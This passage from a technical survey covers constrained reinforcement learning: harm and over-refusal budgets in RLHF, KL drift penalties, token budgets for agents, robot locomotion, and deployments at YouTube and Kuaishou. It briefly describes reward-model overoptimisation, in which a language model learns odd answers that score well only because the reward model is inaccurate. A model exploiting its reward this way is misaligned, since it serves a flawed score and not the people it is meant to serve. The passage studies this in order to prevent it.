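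Two single-seed runs without GRPO's division by the standard deviation show how much the false refusal signal mattered. Harm was 12.7% with the original scores and both budgets. Removing the refusal budget lowered harm to 9.0%, and instead raising that budget from 10% to 26% to allow for the bias lowered harm to 9.5%.

Han also tested different harm budgets with a calibrated scorer. Budgets of 20%, 10% and 5% gave harm rates of 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5% on new prompts. Smaller budgets gave lower harm rates, but halving the budget from 10% to 5% lowered the rate by only about one percentage point and left it above the budget. The multiplier enforces the budget on training prompts, which Han had selected because the starting model sometimes gave harmful answers to them and sometimes didn't. A team that needs a 5% harm rate on new prompts needs to measure the rate on new prompts, and may have to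 train with a smaller budget.

Another run fixed the harm multiplier at 2, close to the calibrated version's final value of 2.09 in the same setting. Harm was 9.7% with the fixed multiplier and 7.1% with the adjusted one, and over-refusal was 4% in both runs. This comparison is similar to the test missing for Safe RLHF and again favours adjusting the multiplier, but each result comes from one seed.

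### A budget for drift from the starting model

RLHF usually penalises how far the trained model moves from the model it started with, measured by KL divergence. The penalty coefficient is written here as τ. Without this penalty, the language model can learn to produce odd answers that score well only because the reward model is inaccurate on them.

The idea of treating drift as a budget is older than Safe RLHF. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler and colleagues chose a target for the KL divergence and adjusted the coefficient during training:

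τ ← τ(1 + 0.1e),

where e is (KL − target)/target, limited to the range from −0.2 to 0.2. The coefficient thus changes by at most 2% per update in either direction. If drift stays far above the target for 20 updates and then falls far below it, about 20 more updates undo the rise, whether the target is tight or loose. The ordinary multiplier update lacks this symmetry.

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023), Moskovitz and colleagues limited the reward score itself. Past a certain score, further gains on a reward model can make the answers worse by the standard the model is supposed to represent. They found this point for each of several reward models and used Lagrange multipliers to keep training from pushing scores past it.

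Most of the later work on harm budgets described here returned to a fixed drift coefficient and used a multiplier only for harm. Dai, Pan and colleagues set the coefficient to 0.1 in all three rounds, and Han set it to 0.02. Safe RLHF puts half the drift penalty into the reward and half into the cost. Because the code then divides reward minus λ times cost by 1 + λ, the drift penalty keeps a weight of 0.05 at every value of λ. A rising λ therefore cannot overwhelm the penalty, but no constraint limits total drift to a set amount.

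### Computing the multiplier before training

The drift penalty also makes it possible to find λ without alternating updates. Huang and colleagues showed how in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024). For a fixed λ, the best policy has a known form. It gives each answer y to prompt x a probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) · exp((R − λC)/τ),

where π₀ is the starting model and R and C are the answer's reward and cost. Substituting this policy into the Lagrangian leaves a function of λ alone:

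g(λ) = τ · E_x[log E_y[exp((R − λC)/τ)]] + λd.

The inner average runs over answers from the starting model, so one set of scored samples is enough to estimate g for every λ. The function is convex, and a simple numerical search finds the λ that minimizes it. The designer then trains the language model once, on R − λC with that λ.

For example, suppose the starting model responds to a dangerous prompt with either a detailed answer (reward 2, cost 1) or a refusal (reward 0, cost 0), each half the time. With τ = 1, meeting a budget of 0.10 requires λ = 4.20, and meeting a budget of 0.05 requires λ = 4.94. With τ = 0.1, the required values are 2.22 and 2.29. Weak drift control therefore makes behaviour very sensitive to λ. As τ approaches zero, behaviour changes abruptly with λ, as in the four-route robot example.

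Because λ does not change during training, this method cannot oscillate or accumulate early violations, but it also cannot correct the trained network if it misses the ideal policy and goes over budget. The estimate of g may also be poor when τ is small. At τ = 0.1, an answer with two more units of penalised reward gets about 500 million times the weight, so a few rare samples can determine the estimate.

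*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* also finds its multiplier from a one-dimensional convex problem, but leaves the model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model generates text. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) keeps the alternating updates but tries to reduce the training they require. Safe RLHF has to train a reward model, a cost model and a language model, so the paper builds instead on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on ranked answers without a separate reinforcement learning stage.

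### Token and step budgets

Many recent language-model experiments limit the number of tokens, tool calls or steps. These limits restrict resource use rather than harm, so they are only analogous to safety budgets. An agent that exceeds its token budget in training wastes some computation, and researchers can let this happen as often as they like.

Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026), in *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, explain why a limit can be too tight to learn from. They define the relative budget as

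ξ = H / E[T],

where H is the token limit and T is the number of tokens the starting model needs to reach its first correct solution. If the average is 1,000 tokens, a limit of 250 gives ξ = 0.25. Almost every attempt then fails with the same reward of zero, and the learner has little to compare. At a very large ξ, learning remains stable but each round adds less. They found the most efficient learning at ξ between 1.5 and 2.0, or 1,500 to 2,000 tokens in this example.

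The theory covers only problems that the starting model can eventually solve. As the model improves, its average solution time falls, so a fixed limit becomes looser relative to that average. If the average drops from 1,000 to 500 tokens, a limit of 2,000 goes from ξ = 2 to ξ = 4, and the designer would have to halve the limit to keep ξ at 2. This is a reason to tighten a token budget gradually, although the theory includes no test of such a schedule.

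*Train Long, Think Short* (2025) tests a token budget that starts generous and tightens during training. It reports higher accuracy than training with the budget fixed at the final limit. This agrees with the simulator results in which a loose start helped.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) combined a tightening schedule with later training on many budgets in *One Policy, Any Budget*. Their agent answers questions using a search engine. In the first phase, the budget falls from five searches to one, and the prompt shows how many searches remain. In the second, the agent sees only the total at the start, and training favours the budgets at which its accuracy lags furthest behind.

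With a budget of five searches, the method answered 43.1% of questions correctly on average across seven benchmarks, compared with 40.3% for the best alternative using the same language model. The alternatives also had different rewards and prompts, so this gain cannot be attributed to the schedule. On one benchmark, accuracy rose from about 40% at five searches to about 42% at eight, a looser limit than any in training. Extrapolating to a limit tighter than any in training would be a harder test.

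The closest parallel to the work on budget-conditioned robots is *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, by Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026). They trained agents to complete tasks in simulated phone apps and a grid world under varying limits on tokens, tool calls or steps. Each agent trained with one type of limit, set at several values. At every turn it received both the total budget and the amount remaining, whereas UCP's policy received only the amount remaining.

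They also learned a separate penalty weight for each budget, because a single constraint over all training episodes would let the agent exceed tight budgets and make up for it on generous ones. The table compares five ways of treating an agent that exceeds its budget. The shortfall is the average gap, in percentage points, between a method's rate of success within budget and the best method's rate at the same budget.

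| Method | Treatment of an over-budget episode | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Dual | Subtracts a learned price plus an amount that grows with the excess | 2.92 |
| Gate | Gives a score of 0 | 3.33 |
| Gate-Neg | Gives a score of −1 | 6.00 |
| Rate | Subtracts a learned price | 7.46 |
| Trunc | Stops the episode at the limit | 7.56 |

Gate, which uses a fixed rule, did much better than Rate, which learns its penalty weight, and almost as well as Dual, so adapting the weight was not enough by itself. Gate-Neg usually stayed within budget more often than the other methods, but it completed fewer tasks, perhaps because the agent became too cautious near the limit. Each method used a single training seed per setting, so the 0.4-point gap between Dual and Gate is too small to rely on.

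Gate's lead over Trunc also shows where the analogy between token budgets and safety budgets fails. Both methods reward only success within budget, but Gate lets the agent continue past the limit during training and learn from what happens. This uses extra computation when the budget is in tokens, but it would cause more accidents if the agent were a robot near people.

One practice that carries over more easily is testing a trained controller against its budget before deploying it. Wang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *When Should an Agent Refresh?*, used a Lagrange multiplier to limit how much computation an agent spends deciding which earlier text to reread. Because the multiplier controls only the expected amount of computation, they tested every saved controller on separate validation tasks and calculated bounds on its computation and success rate. They deployed a learned controller only if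 it met the limit on those tasks, within a small tolerance, and otherwise used a fixed schedule. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, the controller that passed this check raised the success rate from 27.0% to 32.4%. It used 0.524 of the full computation, slightly over the target of 0.50 but within the allowed 0.53.

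## Robots and online services

A real robot that exceeds its safety budget while learning can fall, break or hit someone. As Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI*, each real attempt also takes time, equipment and energy, and often a person to supervise or reset the robot. Researchers therefore often train in simulation and put only the finished policy on hardware, though a few projects have trained on the real machine.

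### Learning on the real machine

Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, trained the Minitaur, a four-legged robot weighing about 7 kg, from scratch on a real floor. The reward was mainly movement in the desired direction, and the constraint limited how far the body tilted. With pitch p (forward or backward tilt) and roll r (sideways tilt), the safety margin at each step is

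min(15° − |p|, 30° − |r|).

The expected margin must be at least zero. The learner was SAC with a Lagrange multiplier on the margin.

Ha and colleagues define the limit for every time step, but a single multiplier can enforce it only on average. A level body is 15° under the limit and a body pitched at 45° is 30° over it, so two level steps offset one step at 45°. The constraint therefore discourages falls but does not rule them out.

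The robot learned to walk forwards and backwards in 1.5 hours on a flat 5-by-2-metre area. Two of three runs needed no human help, and the third needed two manual resets. An earlier project had needed over a hundred resets to learn one walking policy. Training took 5.5 hours on a soft mattress and 4.5 hours on a doormat with crevices, and these surfaces required 20 to 30 manual resets.

The multiplier was only one reason for this result. A scheduler also chose walking directions that led back to the centre, and a hand-designed controller stood the robot up after falls. The test that isolated the safety term was in simulation, where the robot fell about 40 times during training with the multiplier and over 100 times without a safety term. A fixed penalty coefficient of 1 led to fewer falls than the multiplier. But finding that coefficient on the real robot would have required trying worse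 ones, and each bad choice could have caused dozens of extra falls. All the experiments used the same two tilt limits.

Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, applied a multiplier to a real Sawyer robot arm. The arm had to carry a cube to random positions behind obstacles while keeping it in a camera's view at least 95% of the time, a budget of 30 steps out of sight in a 600-step episode. A neural network supplied a separate multiplier for each state. The multipliers started at their maximum, so the arm first learned to keep the cube visible.

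The arm met the visibility limit after about 200 training steps. Its reaching score levelled off after about 2,500 steps, with visibility nearly unchanged. By then the average weights were about 80% on reaching and 20% on visibility. Bohez and colleagues tried only one limit on the arm and ran no other method for comparison.

Several limits were tested on a Minitaur, but only in simulation. The robot had to minimise motor power while walking at or above a target speed, so a higher target was a tighter limit. One policy received the target as an input and trained on targets from 0 to 0.5 m/s. The table compares a fixed penalty coefficient of 0.001 on power with learned multipliers. It shows the difference between actual and target speed, with the power penalty in brackets.

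| Target speed | Fixed coefficient | Learned multipliers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 0.00 (159 W) | 0.00 (142 W) |
| 0.3 m/s | −0.02 (315 W) | +0.02 (188 W) |
| 0.5 m/s | −0.10 (366 W) | +0.05 (361 W) |
| 0.6 m/s | −0.20 (686 W) | −0.04 (774 W) |

The fixed coefficient worked for the slowest of these targets but left the robot too slow when the target was 0.5 m/s. The learned multipliers kept the speed at or above the target throughout the training range. At a target of 0.6 m/s, a tighter limit than any in training, the robot fell slightly short and its power penalty more than doubled. Bohez and colleagues explain that the robot walked faster by lengthening its stride, which eventually made its legs collide. The experiments on budget-conditioned policies described earlier did not test limits tighter than those used in training.

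In a separate test at 0.5 m/s, a single multiplier made the robot alternate between walking too fast and too slowly, while state-dependent multipliers kept it closer to the target. Zhang, Yang and colleagues expect the opposite from a multiplier network, so the effect probably depends on the task.

### Constraints in place of reward weights

In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) present less tuning as the main benefit of constraints. Engineers often train controllers for legged robots with ten or more reward terms and can spend months adjusting the weights. Kim and colleagues kept three terms, for following the commanded velocity, using little torque and moving smoothly. They turned the other requirements into more than ten constraints. Some cap the probability of an event, such as a joint leaving its permitted range or the body touching the ground. Others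 cap an average, such as the speed at which a foot slides on contact.

They trained controllers in simulation for six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot, then tested the approach in simulation and on real hardware. Only one reward coefficient needed adjusting between robots. They report robust walking on difficult terrain, and better safety and task performance than an earlier constrained method that still handled several limits as weighted rewards. They did not aim for safety during training because all of it took place in simulation.

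The training method is the logarithmic barrier, which ACPO also used for its simulated four-legged robot. An untrained policy breaks many of the limits, so the barrier would be undefined. Kim and colleagues therefore reset each limit before every policy update:

current limit = max(d, J_C + αd),

where J_C is the policy's present cost and α is a setting. With d = 5, α = 0.1 and a cost of 60, the limit is 60.5. As the cost falls, the limit follows it down to 5. This is a loose-to-tight budget schedule that depends on the policy's progress.

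The rule also caps the penalty per unit of cost. While the policy is over budget, the gap between cost and limit is always αd, so the penalty per unit is 1/(tαd). For the four-route robot with d = 5 and t = 20, the cap is 0.1 when α = 0.1, which is too low to enforce the budget because λ* is 0.4. When α = 0.01, the cap is 1, which is high enough. Kim and colleagues also standardise the advantages, which rescales the penalty, so this calculation illustrates the rule but does not predict how their robots behave.

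Many of the limits come directly from the specifications of the motors and joints. Robots with different limits also differ in size, mass and motors, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of a limit. There is also little reason to train a robot for a torque its motors cannot produce.

Other limits, such as how high the feet should rise, are design choices. *LoComposition* (2026) treats these as preferences and leaves them out of the formulation. It constrains only what the hardware requires, penalises mechanical power and gives the policy a view of the terrain, so that the gait can emerge from training. Varying the budget would be most informative for the limits that Kim and colleagues include and *LoComposition* omits, because an engineer could reasonably choose different values for them.

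### Video compression at YouTube

Online services have also used constrained reinforcement learning, with constraints on bandwidth or user engagement. Exceeding a bitrate target uses extra network capacity but does not injure anyone, so success in these services is only weak evidence that the methods are safe to use around people.

In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to choose how coarsely to compress each frame of a video. They used MuZero, a reinforcement learning algorithm that plans with a learned model of its environment. The reward was picture quality, and the budget was a target bitrate between 256 and 768 kilobits per second. The agent received the target and the fraction already used, which makes it a budget-conditioned policy.

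In place of a multiplier, the agent competed against its own record. For each video and target, the system kept running averages of quality and of the amount over target. It scored a new attempt as follows:

1. If the attempt or the average was over target, the agent scored +1 for matching or reducing the average excess and −1 for increasing it.
2. If both were within target, the agent scored +1 for matching or improving the average quality and −1 for lowering it.

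If the target is 512 and the average is 520, an attempt at 515 scores +1. Once the average is 512 or lower, the same attempt scores −1, regardless of picture quality.

The agent trained on 20,000 videos with five targets. The test used 3,062 clips at nine targets, four of which were new but within the training range. The table compares the agent with libvpx, the standard encoding software, and with a version of MuZero that used a Lagrange multiplier.

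| Method | Over target | Over by more than 5% | Within 5% of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| libvpx | 64.0% | 6.1% | 71.3% |
| Self-competition | 20.3% | 2.0% | 84.1% |
| Lagrangian | 25.8% | 25.5% | 0.7% |

At equal quality, the self-competing agent's videos were 4.7% smaller than those from libvpx. The Lagrangian version produced much larger videos than libvpx at the same quality, and almost all its encodings missed the target by more than 5%, about a quarter of them above it and the rest below. Mandhane and colleagues' main objection is that no single multiplier suits every video and target. A multiplier that depends on the state and the target, like the one Bohez and colleagues used, would answer that objection. Mandhane and colleagues also found the Lagrangian version hard to tune, so a multiplier may be able to do better than it did here.

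A variant of the agent replaced quality with quality minus 0.005 times the excess bitrate. The coefficient is roughly the average slope of the quality–bitrate curve, so it is an estimate of λ* averaged over videos. The excess is negative below the target, so the agent also gained by using fewer bits than the target allowed. The saving rose to 6.3%, but only 70.1% of encodings came within 5% of the target.

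The agent learned with real encoding software but not on live traffic. According to The Decoder, YouTube then used it on some of its videos and reduced their bitrate by an average of 4%. Google DeepMind (2023) gives the same figure and adds that later work extended the method to how the encoder groups frames, for further savings. The 4% is the company's own figure, and it measures the reduction in video size, not how often the videos met their targets.

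### Recommendation at Kuaishou

At Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, Cai, Xue and colleagues (2023) tried to increase users' watch time without losing too many shares, downloads and comments. Their paper, *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation*, argues that an ordinary Lagrangian reward is poorly suited to this task. Every video has a watch time, but comments are rare (0.24% of records in one public data set), so a single value network learns little about them.

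Their method first trains a policy for interactions alone. It then trains another policy for watch time and penalises its KL divergence from the first. With one interaction policy π₁, the best new policy chooses each action with probability proportional to

π₁(a | s) · exp(A/λ),

where A is the action's advantage in watch time. This is the same form as the drift penalty in language-model training, with π₁ as the starting model. A larger λ keeps the new policy closer to π₁.

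Cai and colleagues trained their policies on the live service. They split users at random into groups, trained for a couple of days, then froze the policies and compared them for a day. The table shows changes relative to the platform's existing ranking model.

| Method | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian reward | +0.31% | −0.71% | +0.15% | −1.31% |
| Interactions only | +0.12% | +5.01% | +1.95% | −0.10% |
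| Two-stage method | +0.38% | +3.38% | +1.73% | −0.62% |

Cai and colleagues regard changes of 0.1% in watch time and 1% in interactions as significant on this platform. By that standard, the two-stage method clearly beat the Lagrangian reward on shares and downloads, but its lead of 0.07 percentage points in watch time was below the threshold. Cai and colleagues describe the Lagrangian approach as using pre-specified multipliers, so the comparison may have been with a fixed weight. The company later launched the two-stage method in full.

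The formal problem in this deployment sets a minimum for each kind of interaction, but the algorithm does not use those minimums and λ is a fixed setting, so there was no budget in the usual sense. The business therefore has to judge whether the 0.62% drop in comments was acceptable. In offline tests with five values of λ, watch time fell as λ rose, while interactions were highest at λ = 0.0001 and lower at the smallest and largest values.

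### What a single deployed budget can show

A deployment with one budget can show that the method works on real equipment and, if someone measures the cost, that the policy met the limit, but not how the policy would have behaved under another budget. In the simulator study by Spoor and colleagues, only the runs at a second limit revealed that tightening the budget reduced reward far more in PointGoal1 than in PointCircle1. Tightening the Minitaur's tilt limits could resemble either case.

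Results at a single budget also do not show whether the constraint had any effect. A robot might have stayed within its limit without the constraint, and only an unconstrained run can test this.

The final multiplier gives some information about other budgets, because each further unit of budget can add at most λ* to the best return. For the Sawyer arm, weights of 80% and 20% correspond to a multiplier of 0.25. If this were the exact λ* for an average limit, lowering the required visibility from 95% to 85% could raise the reaching score by at most 0.025 per step, out of a maximum of 1. The real figure is less certain, because the arm's multiplier varied by state and its policy was probably not optimal.

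Trying several penalty weights is more reliable than trying one. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares three fixed weights on power use. With a weight of 0, the robot used 17.7 watts and had a speed error of 7.9%. A weight of 0.1 gave 16.2 watts and 8.3%, and a weight of 1 gave 13.7 watts and 9.2%. An engineer who tried only 0.1 would not know that raising the weight to 1 saves another 2.5 watts and adds only 0.9 percentage points of speed error.

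The same kind of test with different budgets looks feasible on a small robot. At 1.5 hours per run, Ha and colleagues could have compared three tilt limits on flat ground, with five runs each, in about 23 hours of robot time. Looser limits might cause more falls, so the robot would need to withstand them. An online service can run the comparison more easily because it already divides its users into random groups. Kuaishou could set a different minimum number of shares or comments for each group, if its algorithm enforced those minimums.
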